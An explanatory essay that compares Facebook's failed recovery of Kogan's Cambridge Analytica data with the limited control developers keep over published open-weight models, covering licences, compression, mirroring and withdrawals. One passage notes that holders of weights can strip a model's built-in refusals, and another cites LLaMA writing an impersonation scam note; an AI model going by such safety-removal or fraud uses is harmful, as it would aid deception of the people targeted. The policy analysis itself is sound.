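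These emails became public because Karl Racine, the attorney general of the District of Columbia, sued Facebook over Cambridge Analytica and fought to unseal them. CBS News' *Inside Facebook, "speculation" about Cambridge Analytica as early as September 2015* quotes his March 2019 motion, in which he said that an employee based in Washington had "warned the company". The employee's location mattered because Facebook was arguing that Racine had no jurisdiction. His office also described the exchange as a discussion of how Cambridge Analytica and others had violated Facebook's policies, according to Good Morning America's *Facebook staff suspected Cambridge Analytica was harvesting data months before public reports*.

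When Facebook and Racine agreed to release the emails that August, Grewal (2019) wrote in *Document Holds the Potential for Confusion* that they concerned a separate matter. An employee had passed on a competitor's rumours that Cambridge Analytica was scraping public profiles, and an engineer had looked into them and found no evidence. Grewal said that Facebook did not learn until December that Kogan had sold data to Cambridge Analytica.

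The emails support Grewal on the main point. CBS News' *Facebook Staff Had Concerns About 'Sketchy' Cambridge Analytica Year Before 2016 Election* reports that they appear to show Facebook learning of Kogan's role only in December. The employees had suspected Cambridge Analytica of scraping, and an investigation into that would have had little chance of finding the transfer. Scraping leaves traces on Facebook's servers, such as one program opening huge numbers of pages. But Cambridge Analytica had received its data from GSR, and Kogan's app had permission to make the original requests.

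Facebook had other contacts with the people involved. In November 2015 it hired Joseph Chancellor, Kogan's business partner. Kogan told a US Senate hearing in 2018 that he and Chancellor had each discussed their activities with Facebook, and that the company gave no sign of concern. The *Fourth Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2025), written by Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, lawyers for a group of Facebook's investors, alleges that Facebook met the two men before the press reports to discuss what they had learned from their work for Cambridge Analytica. If the investors prove this, some people at Facebook knew about the project earlier than the company has said. The hiring of Chancellor is established, but it does not by itself show that the staff who enforced the Platform's rules knew where the data had gone.

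### December 2015 and the two years after it

On 11 December 2015 The Guardian reported that Kogan had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users and used it to build personality profiles for Cambridge Analytica. The article focused on Ted Cruz's campaign for the Republican presidential nomination, and other outlets took up the story within hours, including Fortune in *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon* (Leswing, 2015). The accusation was therefore public in 2015, but for more than two years the public did not know that Facebook had checked it and found that Kogan had broken its rules.

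The Guardian showed Facebook its allegations before publication. In a statement for the article, Facebook promised "swift action" against companies that misused data, including banning them and requiring them to destroy it. On the day of publication, one employee asked colleagues to speed up their review of Cambridge Analytica because the firm was "now a PR issue". Another, who administered the Platform Policy, wrote to Kogan and Cambridge Analytica. Within days, both confirmed that Kogan had used Facebook data to create personality scores and had given the scores to Cambridge Analytica. The employee who had written to them concluded that this broke Facebook's rules and told others in the legal, policy, communications, operations, privacy and research groups.

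Facebook banned the app on 17 December. The ban could not protect much friend data, because the app had already lost access to it in May, when version 1 closed. Facebook also told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete what they had, and over the next sixteen months it collected written assurances that they had done so. In his, from June 2016, Kogan admitted giving Cambridge Analytica names, birthdays, locations and likes as well as scores, although both parties had mentioned only scores the previous December.

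Facebook did not carry out the ban it had threatened in The Guardian. It removed one app but, as Rennie records, left Kogan and Cambridge Analytica free to use the Platform until March 2018. Cambridge Analytica also remained an advertiser. The SEC alleges that between August and November 2016 some of Facebook's political advertising staff knew the firm was naming its Facebook ad audiences after personality traits. Employees handling Facebook's response to The Guardian also shared a video in which Nix described targeting voters by personality. This evidence gave Facebook a reason to ask again whether Cambridge Analytica had kept Kogan's data, although the firm could have obtained personality data elsewhere.

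Facebook also did not tell the people whose data Kogan had taken. Tom had never heard of Kogan. A warning could not have brought his data back, but it could have prompted him to ask Kogan to delete it, or to change his settings before another friend installed another app. Section 2.8 of the Platform Policy required developers to delete a person's data, including friend data, if that person asked.

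Facebook's best defence is that it may have considered the matter closed, because it had removed the app, demanded deletion and received assurances that the data were gone. That defence is weaker after June 2016, when Facebook learned that the earlier account of the transfer was incomplete. It also addresses only the danger of further misuse. Cambridge Analytica had already held the profiles for months before anyone asked for their deletion, and the people profiled still did not know that it had obtained their data.

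In March 2018 The New York Times and The Guardian told Facebook that they were about to publish new stories, and Times reporters suggested that Cambridge Analytica had not deleted the data. On the evening of Friday 16 March, before the stories appeared, Facebook announced that it was suspending Kogan, Wylie, Cambridge Analytica and its parent group. This was the first time Facebook had publicly confirmed what it had learned in 2015. It notified affected users later in 2018.

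### What investors and reporters heard

The SEC's case covered the period between those two dates. Listed companies in the United States must tell investors about the main risks to their business. Facebook's annual report of 28 January 2016, published a few weeks after Kogan confirmed the transfer, warned that users' data "may be improperly accessed, used, or disclosed" if developers did not protect it. Facebook repeated this kind of warning in every annual and quarterly report until March 2018.

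A warning that misuse may happen is accurate if no serious misuse has come to light. The SEC argued that after December 2015 such a warning gave investors the false impression that none had happened. *SEC Enforcement* (2019), a post on a website for corporate lawyers, traces the principle to a 1981 appeals court decision, which held that it is prudent to warn of something that may happen but deceitful to call it merely possible when it has already happened.

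Users and advertisers could hardly have turned against Facebook over a finding it had not published, so the lack of a backlash would have been weak support if Facebook had argued that the damage to its business was still hypothetical. Its shares fell from $185.09 to $172.56 on the first trading day after the announcement and ended the week at $159.39, a loss of about 14%. Some of that loss may not reflect the events of 2015, since investors had also just heard that copies of the data might still exist.

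According to the SEC, more than 30 employees knew of the violation, including senior managers in the communications, legal, operations, policy and privacy groups. Several of them attended the quarterly meetings at which Facebook decided what to disclose, but nobody raised it. Facebook also did not tell its auditors or outside lawyers, and the employees who monitored developers never saw the draft warnings about developers. The SEC alleged that Facebook "knew, or should have known" that its reports were misleading, so its case does not depend on Facebook having planned to deceive investors. Much of the complaint describes information that never reached the people who wrote the reports.

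That explanation does not account for what Facebook told the press, because its communications group knew about the violation. When reporters asked about Cambridge Analytica in February 2017, the group referred them to that company's statement that it "does not use data from Facebook". In March, the group told reporters, "Our investigation to date has not uncovered anything that suggests wrongdoing."

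A longer version of that sentence appeared in The Guardian on 4 March, according to the investors' complaint reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024). It referred only to Cambridge Analytica's work on the Trump and Brexit campaigns. Facebook could defend that version as an answer to a narrower question, but the version The Intercept published on 30 March had no such limit. In the same article, Cambridge Analytica denied doing any work with Facebook likes. Nine months earlier, Facebook had received a statement from Kogan that contradicted this denial.

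Facebook agreed to pay $100 million in a settlement that the SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors About the Risks* (2019) announced on 24 July 2019. A court entered the final judgment on 22 August. Facebook settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court decided whether they were true. The law firm Simpson Thacher's *Regulatory and Enforcement Alert* (2019) described the case as part of a growing tendency to treat a company's silence about operational misconduct as securities fraud, and warned that large, complex companies could find it hard to check every operational problem against their risk warnings. In Facebook's case, however, the relevant staff had identified the problem and agreed that it was a violation.

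### Late knowledge, then silence

The third step of the argument from Facebook to open weights is that Facebook learned of a serious breach late. This is correct, since the last delivery took place about seven months before The Guardian's report. The delay is also a relevant similarity, because it resulted from the data having left Facebook's control. GSR and Cambridge Analytica could exchange files without using Facebook's servers, just as people can pass on downloaded weights without contacting the developer.

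Facebook was in some ways better placed to respond to misuse than a developer of open weights. It knew who Kogan was, he had accepted its rules, and an employee could write to him on the day the story appeared. A developer whose model is used in a fraud or a cyberattack may not know who downloaded it. Reporters on the Facebook story also had evidence including internal documents and, by 2018, an interview with Wylie, while someone who misuses a model alone may leave much less for a journalist to find.

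Facebook's silence after December 2015 is weaker evidence against open weights, because the spread of copies did not cause the silence. The company knew what had happened and could have told its users that month. A developer that learns that its weights have been misused can publish what it knows, though it often won't have a list of the people harmed. It may still be tempted to say nothing, since an announcement would draw attention to a model it cannot withdraw.

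## Why Facebook could not get the data back

Even if Facebook had told the public everything in December 2015, it would still have had to recover files from computers it did not control, and it had five ways to try.

| Method | What it could achieve | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off access | Stop new collection, but not remove stored copies | Banned the app in December 2015, but Kogan and Cambridge Analytica only in March 2018 |
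| Demand deletion | Persuade a holder who was willing to comply | Told Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the data in December 2015 |
| Require a deletion certificate | Make a named person answerable for a false statement | Collected certificates between June 2016 and April 2017 |
| Audit | Find copies on the machines the auditors could examine | Sent auditors to Cambridge Analytica in March 2018, who stood down the same evening |
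| Sue | Win damages, or court orders to disclose and delete | Signed a settlement with Kogan in June 2016 |

Cutting off access could not remove a file from Cambridge Analytica's servers, but it could have made the file less useful. Cambridge Analytica sorted people into lists by personality. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada notes that it turned such lists into "custom audiences", groups of people chosen to see particular adverts on Facebook. This step depended on Facebook's advertising system, but Facebook did not stop the firm from buying adverts until March 2018, according to Facebook's written answers to US senators in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2018). An earlier ban would have prevented Cambridge Analytica from openly using the profiles on Facebook, though it could still have used them for letters,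 phone calls and adverts elsewhere.

### The deletion certificates

A deletion certificate is a data holder's signed statement that it has destroyed the data. The Canadian commissioner's report lists the assurances Facebook received, some less formal than a certificate.

| Date | Who gave the assurance | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2016 | Cambridge Analytica | Written confirmation |
| 11 June 2016 | Kogan | Certificate |
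| 7 July 2016 | Toronto Laboratory for Social Neuroscience | Certificate |
| 16 August 2016 | Eunoia Technologies, Wylie's company | Certificate |
| 6 September 2016 | SCL group, Cambridge Analytica's parent | Statement to Facebook |
| 3 April 2017 | SCL Elections and Cambridge Analytica | Certificate |

A British parliamentary committee published the certificates of Nix, Wylie and Kogan in May 2018. Business Insider India's *Facebook's scramble to clean up the Cambridge Analytica data scandal laid bare* (2018) reports that Nix and Wylie signed short statements that they had deleted the data from all storage "under my direct or influential control". Nix's copy is undated, but it is probably the April 2017 certificate, because that is the only one from his companies on the Canadian list.

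Because such a statement covered only data under the signatory's control, someone could sign it honestly while a former colleague still had a copy on a laptop. A signatory who lied risked a legal claim only if somebody found the data.

Kogan signed the same statement as part of a longer settlement with Facebook. He paid nothing, but he had to keep the terms confidential, and Facebook could recover $25,000 if he broke them. That was small compared with the more than $500,000 that Cambridge Analytica and SCL Elections had spent on the project. Business Insider India dates the settlement to November 2016, but the SEC says June, which fits the date of the certificate in the Canadian report.

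In the settlement, Kogan admitted that Cambridge Analytica had received more than scores, and he told Facebook that the Toronto laboratory and Eunoia had also received data or material derived from it. Facebook then obtained certificates from both, but Cambridge Analytica took almost ten more months to certify that it had received the underlying data and deleted it.

Facebook told the British committee that it had followed up media reports about Cambridge Analytica, but that "this led us back to their legal certification from January 2016", according to the Bailiwick Express. This check was circular, because Facebook relied on the same certification that the reports had given it reason to doubt.

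Facebook also told the committee, Silicon Republic reported, that Cambridge Analytica had certified that it never used the data commercially. The SEC alleges that the firm used Kogan's scores to target adverts in its political consulting work. In October 2016 Facebook's lawyers and political advertising staff discussed a Washington Post article, which reported that Cambridge Analytica combined psychological tests with "likes" from social media sites. This method was very similar to Kogan's, and the firm had told Facebook that it had no commercial use for the data he supplied. The article did not prove that the firm had kept that data.

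### The audit that stopped the same evening

In March 2018 Britain's Channel 4 News obtained a cache of the data from a source at Cambridge Analytica, although the firm insisted it had deleted everything. Facebook now had to find out whether the certificates were false.

On 19 March Facebook announced that it had hired Stroz Friedberg, a firm that searches computers for evidence. According to Facebook's *Pursuing Forensic Audits to Investigate Cambridge Analytica Claims* (2018), Cambridge Analytica had agreed to give the auditors complete access to its servers and systems. Kogan had also agreed verbally to be audited, but Wylie had so far declined.

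The auditors were in Cambridge Analytica's London office that evening. They stood down at the request of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which was seeking a warrant to search the office. Facebook reported this less than four hours after announcing the audit.

Damian Collins, the member of Parliament who chaired the committee investigating the affair, said that such investigations "need to be undertaken by the proper authorities" (Fortune, 2018). He also said that lawyers acting for Facebook had been in the office with the auditors. There was good reason to object to their presence, because the ICO was investigating Facebook too, and an interested party that searches a computer before the investigators do can alter the evidence on it, even by accident.

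The ICO's request ended Facebook's only known attempt to inspect the servers, and the audit was still on hold in mid-2018. But the request does not explain why Facebook had not sent auditors in the previous 27 months.

### Why nobody could prove deletion

Facebook had no record of the copies that Kogan made on his own machines, so somebody had to search for them. Finding one surviving copy would prove that deletion had failed, but confirming that all the copies were gone would require searching every place where one might be.

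The ICO searched far more widely than Facebook's auditors could have. The material it reviewed included 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents, according to its final letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020). Some devices were damaged or encrypted, and several senior figures refused interviews.

The search turned up what appeared to be samples of Kogan's Facebook data at various stages of processing. Servers and several people's Gmail accounts also held data that seemed to come from GSR and Cambridge Analytica. There was evidence that staff at Cambridge Analytica, Eunoia and the universities of Cambridge and Toronto had received some of it. An audit confined to the servers in Cambridge Analytica's office would have missed anything people kept only in personal email.

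Even when the ICO had a file, it could not always tell whether the data came from Kogan's app. Cambridge Analytica had combined the Facebook data with commercial data it had bought, mostly about American voters. By one estimate, it bought more than 130 billion data points. A birthday copied from a Facebook profile looks the same as one bought from a data broker, so a merged file may not show where its data came from.

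In the end, the ICO required the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their data. The same method had failed for Facebook, but the ICO had legal powers to back it up. It had already prosecuted SCL Elections for disobeying an enforcement notice, and the company was fined £18,000. The ICO also found that Cambridge Analytica had drawn up plans to move its data abroad, out of the regulator's reach, but had gone out of business first.

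By then the ICO held copies too. It began returning material to SCL's administrators and destroying data and models where necessary. At a later UK parliamentary hearing, the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said her office was still deciding what to keep and what it could dispose of.

### Scores and formulas that outlive the data

Deleting every profile would not have undone the work that Kogan had based on them. Suppose that his algorithm used the simplest kind of prediction formula. For one personality trait, it would calculate a person's score as

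score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Each x stands for one Facebook page and equals 1 if the person likes that page and 0 otherwise. Each w is the amount that liking the page raises or lowers the score, and b is the starting value. To find b and the w's, Kogan would compare the survey participants' likes with their answers. He could then erase all the participants' data and still score anyone whose likes he could obtain.

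Kogan's real algorithm may have been more complicated, but any trained model, including a language model, keeps working after its developer deletes the data it learned from.

The scores can also still be used after the formula is deleted. Once GSR had attached a personality score to Tom's voter record, Cambridge Analytica could use the score without knowing which pages he liked or how Kogan had calculated it. A complete recall would therefore have had to cover the profiles, the formula and the scores. Facebook understood part of this in 2015, when it told both Kogan and Cambridge Analytica to delete the scores.

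In July 2019 Kogan and Nix agreed to settlements with the FTC. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* sets out the terms. Each man had to identify, under oath, everyone with whom he had shared the app's data or anything derived from it. Each also had to destroy the data and any work based on it, "including any algorithms or equations", generally within ten days, and then swear that he had done so. The FTC later made the orders final, and they last twenty years (Benton Institute, *FTC Grants Final Approval to Settlement with Former Cambridge Analytica CEO*).

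The FTC's *Final Order* of 25 November 2019 imposed similar terms on Cambridge Analytica and also permanently forbade it to use, sell or benefit from the data. The order made an exception for material held by the ICO, which the company had to delete within ten days of getting it back.

These orders were much stronger than Facebook's certificates, because a false statement under oath is a crime and a list of recipients gives investigators leads. But the orders came more than four years after the last delivery, when Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt. They also bound only Kogan, Nix, the company, its successors and people who knowingly acted with it, so someone who had obtained a copy and was acting alone had no duty under them. In the decision that accompanied the final order, Phillips wrote that individuals or other entities still had the data or models based on them. The FTC never had to prove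 this at a hearing, but the ICO's discoveries make it easy to believe.

### The search for other apps

In March 2018 Facebook also promised to investigate every app that had obtained a large amount of information before it changed the Platform in 2014. It planned to identify these apps and pick out the suspicious ones, then question their developers and, where necessary, send auditors. It would ban any app whose developer refused to take part.

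By mid-2018 Facebook had examined thousands of apps and suspended about 200 while it looked into them further. It told the senators that these came from a handful of developers, including Kogan, and that many seemed to be test versions never released to the public. It had also suspended 14 newer apps with apparent links to AggregateIQ, a company associated with Cambridge Analytica. About a thousand people had installed those 14 apps.

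In September 2019 Facebook announced that it had suspended tens of thousands of apps from about 400 developers. The total was 69,000, according to court records unsealed in Massachusetts that month. Facebook had suspended most of them because their developers did not cooperate with the investigation, and it had flagged about 10,000 for possible misuse of personal data. Suspending an app stops it from collecting more data but does not reveal what an uncooperative developer already has.

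Five months before those figures came out, the Canadian commissioner complained in a report that Facebook had never defined a "large" amount of data and had supplied no measurements of how well the review worked. The commissioner wanted the review to cover all apps and users to be able to see which of their friends' apps had access to their information. Facebook refused both requests. It said a list of friends' apps would confuse people, because Facebook could not determine which apps had actually obtained their data.

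If that was true, Facebook could not have warned everyone affected. The cause was that Facebook either had not kept a full record of who received what or could not search the one it had, not that data is easy to copy. Facebook's own servers had sent every reply, and in 2013 its staff had been able to count the requests that particular apps made over 30 days. A company that keeps a record of who received its data can at least contact the recipients later.

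### Could Facebook have done more?

Facebook may have failed to get the data back because recovery was technically impossible, or because it did not try hard enough while it still could. The better explanation depends on the date.

Facebook could still have prevented the transfer in May 2014. On 7 May it refused Kogan's request to collect more data through his app and to keep the app's existing access under the new rules. Facebook objected that the app did not use the data to improve what its users saw. The request covered data the app was already collecting, so the objection applied to that data too, and Rennie thought it significant that Facebook still did not examine how Kogan used it. Kogan's contract with SCL Elections came four weeks later. Facebook had no evidence yet that he meant to sell anything, but if it had suspended the app for requesting too much, he could not have used it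 to collect data for Cambridge Analytica that summer.

Once Kogan had delivered the data, Facebook probably could not have recovered all of it. Facebook did not know about the Toronto laboratory or Eunoia until Kogan told it. Even with search warrants and years to work, the ICO could not always identify the data when it found them. Nobody could retrieve what Cambridge Analytica had already learned about which voters to target.

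Facebook could still have reduced the number of copies and their use. In early 2016 it could have asked for an audit instead of accepting a written confirmation. Cambridge Analytica agreed to an audit in March 2018 under intense public pressure, and might not have agreed two years earlier. But in 2016 the company was a paying advertiser in an American election year, so Facebook could have made continued advertising depend on an inspection. An inspection might have uncovered the raw data that Cambridge Analytica had not mentioned, even if it missed the copies in private email accounts.

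The ICO also blamed Facebook's conduct, not just the technology. When it fined the company £500,000, the maximum under the law that applied, Denham said Facebook had failed to protect its users' privacy "before, during and after" the unlawful use of their data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO confirms Facebook’s £500,000 fine and is to give evidence in Parliament*.

The fourth step of the argument from Facebook to open weights is that Facebook had no means of recall. This is true of complete recall, but Facebook had some leverage, because it had only a handful of recipients to pursue and one of them wanted to keep buying its adverts. Even a diligent developer usually has no such leverage over people who download weights it has posted publicly.

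## What a developer can do after its weights are released

Facebook knew whom to contact when it tried to recover Kogan's data. A developer that publishes weights often has no list of recipients, and its options afterwards depend on what it can still see. Muse Glimmer, the small model that Meta released in August 2026, is a good example because its files, its licence and some of its copies are public.

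### From upload to private use

Meta put Glimmer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 10 August. Until then it had complete control and could choose the licence, write the description and decide whether people had to ask for the files. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users who ask must share their username and email address with the model's publisher, who can also require other details. Publishers commonly use gating for early research versions. It gives them a list of people to contact if something goes wrong, although anyone planning a fraud can open an email account under a false name.

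Without such a gate, the publisher mostly sees totals. Hugging Face counts requests for certain files on its own servers and collects nothing from the user's computer, according to its *Models Download Stats*. *Publisher Analytics* describes the daily figures that the publisher gets for each model. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Analytics for model downloads*, a publisher asked who was using a model and was told that, for privacy reasons, the company does not log which user downloads which model. A later message concerned a model with a million downloads, whose publisher had "no way of answering" when people asked how others used it.

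The compressed version of Glimmer had 136,783 downloads in one month, according to its description page, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. Downloads don't measure how many people have the model, because one person may download the files several times and one download can supply a whole company.

Anyone who has the files can also upload them again, which programmers call mirroring. For example, the account arpecious (2026) offers a model under the new name *Optime 30B* with Glimmer's description attached, so the page still lists Meta as the author. Meta can find public copies like this one if it searches for them, but not copies that people pass to each other on a memory stick.

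Many copies are also smaller than the original. A model with N weights, each stored in b bits, takes up

N × b / 8 bytes.

Glimmer has about 29.6 billion weights, which fill about 59 GB at the usual 16 bits each, too much for a home computer's graphics card. Rounding each weight to about four bits shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of the size. Meta's smaller compressed file takes 16.8 GB, without the part that handles images, and fits on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The model lost 1% of its accuracy on average across 15 common tests.

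The same method works on much larger models. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights that runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. At 16 bits the weights would need about 1,632 GB, so they only fit after compression. The model is twice the size of the Llama model whose hardware costs Solaiman and colleagues estimated. Companies other than Meta can also do the compression. The software company Unsloth has posted its own compressed copy, *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, still labelled with Meta's licence.

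Compressing a model by rounding its weights makes copies easier to run and harder to trace. A website can recognise an exact copy of a file by its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents, but rounding changes the fingerprint. The ICO had similar trouble identifying Facebook data that Cambridge Analytica had merged with data from brokers.

Developers often fine-tune the model next. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) puts the practical minimum for this at one data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, if the developer trains only a small set of extra numbers that adjust the model. Retraining all the weights takes eight such processors. People who have the weights can also remove the model's built-in refusals. Meta learns about a modified version only if its maker publishes it or somebody reports it.

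When a person runs the model at home, the developer cannot see what they do with it. Glimmer works without an internet connection, and Hugging Face recommends it for uses that need privacy, such as analysing documents. A law firm can use it to keep clients' papers off other companies' servers, but someone could also use it to write fraudulent letters without leaving a record on those servers.

Meta cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Some early compressed files of Glimmer contained a template that could give the model conflicting instructions about how hard to think. Meta posted corrected files and asked people to download them again. This fault was minor, but Meta would have to handle a dangerous one the same way. Facebook, by contrast, could change what every app received by changing its own servers, as it did when it closed version 1 of the Graph API.

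Use of large models is easier to trace because few people own the hardware to run them. Meta lists Together AI, Fireworks AI and several other companies that run Muse Spark Open on their servers and sell access to it. These companies can keep records and turn away customers, so Meta can ask them for help. But a customer they turn away can try another company or download the weights.

### Meta's releases from LLaMA to Muse Spark Open

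Meta has moved between caution and openness more than once. In February 2023 it let approved researchers download the weights of its first LLaMA model. Within days the whole model was on BitTorrent, where users copy pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server.

In June 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, the leading members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They accepted that outside researchers can find and fix faults in an open model, and that leaving AI to a few companies would hurt competition. But they complained that Meta had released this model with few safeguards and "should have known" that it would spread. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which a person pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it.

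The senators gave Meta nine days to answer nine sets of questions. They asked how many researchers it had approved and on what criteria, what it had done to stop the weights from spreading, and whether it had tracked where they went. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API instead. Most of these questions could have been asked about Facebook's app developers in 2014. The senators did not mention Cambridge Analytica in their letter, but they reminded Zuckerberg that Meta is under an FTC consent decree that began with Facebook's earlier privacy violations.

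The leak did not make Meta more restrictive. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 to the public, including most businesses, and it published the weights of later versions too. Meta's caution came in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta's next flagship, presented in its *Introducing Muse Spark* in April 2026, was a closed model.

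Glimmer was Meta's first open release in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Zuckerberg used the release to call for lower American barriers to open models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

Meta also kept its promise to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, publishing them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. The published version differs from the one Meta had been running. In PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a team at Meta explains that it received extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when it runs without the separate safeguards that surround a model on a company's servers. Software for fine-tuning it was ready the same day.

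Meta had offered Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model for about two months by then. A developer that offers a closed model before releasing its weights can watch how people misuse it while it can still cut off their access. Facebook had no equivalent trial period with friend data. Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is holding back its more advanced model, Muse Wonder.

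### What a licence can do

Like Facebook's old Platform Policy, Meta's Llama licences tried to govern downstream use. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who used the model agreed to avoid a list of forbidden uses. Anyone who passed the model on had to include the licence, and a new model built from it had to have a name beginning with "Llama". If a user broke a term, Meta could end the agreement, and the user then had to "delete and cease use of" the model.

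Facebook's experience shows that a duty to delete is hard to enforce. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica were required to delete Facebook users' data, and Facebook could not tell whether they had done so. The Llama 3.2 licence gives Meta no right to inspect a user's computers and does not require users to report what they do with the model. Meta relied partly on tips, and its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) gives an email address for reporting violations.

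Llama 4's policy bans many activities, including fraud, malware, espionage, military uses and attempts to remove safety measures. It also bans inferring private or sensitive information about people without a legal right to do so. That would probably cover someone who used Llama to guess voters' personalities from their online activity, as Kogan did with Facebook data.

The ban on military use did not stop a Chinese research project from adapting Llama. In a paper published in June 2024, six researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, a tool intended to help with intelligence work and operational decisions. They had built it by fine-tuning an early 13-billion-weight Llama model on military dialogue. Reuters brought the paper to wide attention that November. The paper showed that the researchers had built the tool,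 but not that any military unit relied on it.

Meta replied that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and broke its use policy. It also played down the importance of one outdated American model, given how much China was investing in its own AI. The first answer is about permission, and it was of little practical use because Meta could not switch the model off. The licence sends disputes to the courts of California, which can do little to a military institute in Beijing. The second answer is about marginal risk, and it could be right even if the licence had failed completely. A few days later Meta announced that it would let American national security agencies and their contractors use Llama, so the ban now depended partly on which country's military wanted to use the model.

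For Glimmer, Meta dropped this kind of restriction. It chose Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, change, sell and pass on the material for any purpose. The conditions mostly concern credit and labelling. Anyone who passes on the files must include the licence, keep existing notices and mark any files they have changed. The licence's copyright permission is "irrevocable", so Meta cannot later cancel it if it dislikes what a user is doing.

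Apache 2.0 contains no acceptable-use policy. A person who uses Glimmer to write fraudulent letters may be committing a crime, but can do so without breaking any term of the licence. Kogan, by contrast, broke several of Facebook's rules. Glimmer's description mentions a separate usage policy and puts illegal uses out of scope, but permission under Apache 2.0 does not depend on obeying any other document.

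After the breach, Facebook's rules gave it grounds to ban Kogan's app and demand deletion of the data, and gave regulators a standard for judging what he had done. All of this depended on knowing who he was. A rule has little effect on a violator nobody can identify, and Transformer found no public case in which Meta had enforced Llama's terms.

License restrictions do affect businesses with lawyers, which are the users least likely to commit fraud. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Willison (2026) welcomed the "clean Apache 2.0 license" as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licenses. A business that builds on Glimmer need not worry that Meta will decide its product falls under a forbidden use. But a use policy gives websites and hosting companies a simple reason to remove a harmful version, and they can sometimes act when the developer cannot.

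Meta released Muse Spark Open, the more powerful model, under its own Muse Model License rather than the Apache 2.0 license it has used elsewhere. The Muse license has what Meta calls limited commercial terms, which let many developers use the model for free.

### Attempts to take a model back

Developers have tried several times to withdraw weights, and the results are much alike even though the reasons differ.

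After the LLaMA leak, Meta sent takedown requests under American copyright law, which gives websites a strong incentive to remove material when its owner complains. In March 2023 GitHub, a site for sharing code, removed a program that downloaded the weights. This made LLaMA a little harder to find but did not affect the copies on BitTorrent. The legal basis for the requests was also uncertain, because copyright normally protects human authorship and a training program calculates the weights.

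The same spring, researchers at Stanford University closed a public demonstration of Alpaca, a chatbot they had made from LLaMA. The senators' letter attributes the closure to Alpaca's incorrect and troubling answers, and a headline cited in the letter also gives rising costs as a reason. Because the demonstration ran on a server, nobody could use it after the closure, but LLaMA itself was unaffected.

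Companies behind the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 twice tried to withdraw its weights. Runway, one of those companies, posted the weights in October 2022. Stability AI, which had funded much of the work, asked Hugging Face to take them down but quickly dropped the request. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that LAION-5B, the huge collection of web images from which the model's training data came, included images of child sexual abuse. Runway deleted its official copy of the model in August 2024 without a public explanation. By then people had been downloading the model for almost two years, and copies hosted elsewhere stayed online.

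Microsoft acted far more quickly with WizardLM-2, a language model that some of its researchers released in April 2024. They removed it within about a day, explaining that they had accidentally skipped a test for toxic output that the company required, but by then other users had downloaded the weights, and they posted them again. The researchers had released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allowed others to keep and share it.

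In more recent cases, copies have also remained usable after the developer restricted access. In September 2025 Microsoft took down the code of VibeVoice, a speech generator it had released the month before, after finding that people were using it in ways the company had not intended. Copies survived on other accounts. That autumn Google removed Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had generated a false criminal accusation against her. Google left Gemma available to developers, and copies on other people's computers kept working.

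In each case the developer could shut down the services it ran and delete the files it had posted. This can still be worth doing, because many people look for a model only in its official place, and a casual user may give up when the link stops working. But people also learn from a withdrawal that the model is about to become scarce, much as developers learned from Facebook's year of notice how long they had to collect friend data. Those most determined to keep a copy are likely to act first.

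### More control, and still a failure

Facebook and a developer of open weights had quite different means of control once something had left their servers.

| Control | Facebook and app data | A developer and published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Future access | Could cut off an app's requests at any time | Downloaded copies need no further access; the developer can only withhold later models |
| Identity of recipients | Knew each app's developer, but not everyone to whom that developer gave data | Usually has a count of downloads; has usernames and email addresses if it gated the model |
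| Logs | Its servers handled every request, but it later said it could not determine which apps had obtained a person's data | Sees no private use; hosting companies may have records of what their customers do |
| Contract | Restricted the purpose, transfer and sale of data | Llama's licences restrict use; Apache 2.0 does not |
| Audit | Got Cambridge Analytica's agreement in March 2018, then stood down for the ICO | Has no right of inspection under the Llama 3.2 licence and seldom knows whom to inspect |
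| Recall | Demanded deletion from known holders but could not confirm it | Can demand deletion for a breach under the Llama 3.2 licence, but cannot cancel permission under Apache 2.0 |

One could argue from the table that a developer of open weights should expect to do worse than Facebook, which had more control and still failed.

This would follow if Facebook had used its controls fully and found them too weak, but it did not. It left Kogan's app running in 2014, and after the breach it settled for written assurances. The breach is therefore evidence of how Facebook used its controls, and we can learn very little from it about how safe a system with fewer controls would be.

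Facebook's lack of effort explains most of what happened, so its record is poor evidence that controls of this kind do not work. But lack of effort does not fully explain why the recall of data was incomplete, since even the ICO's long search could not determine where every file had come from.

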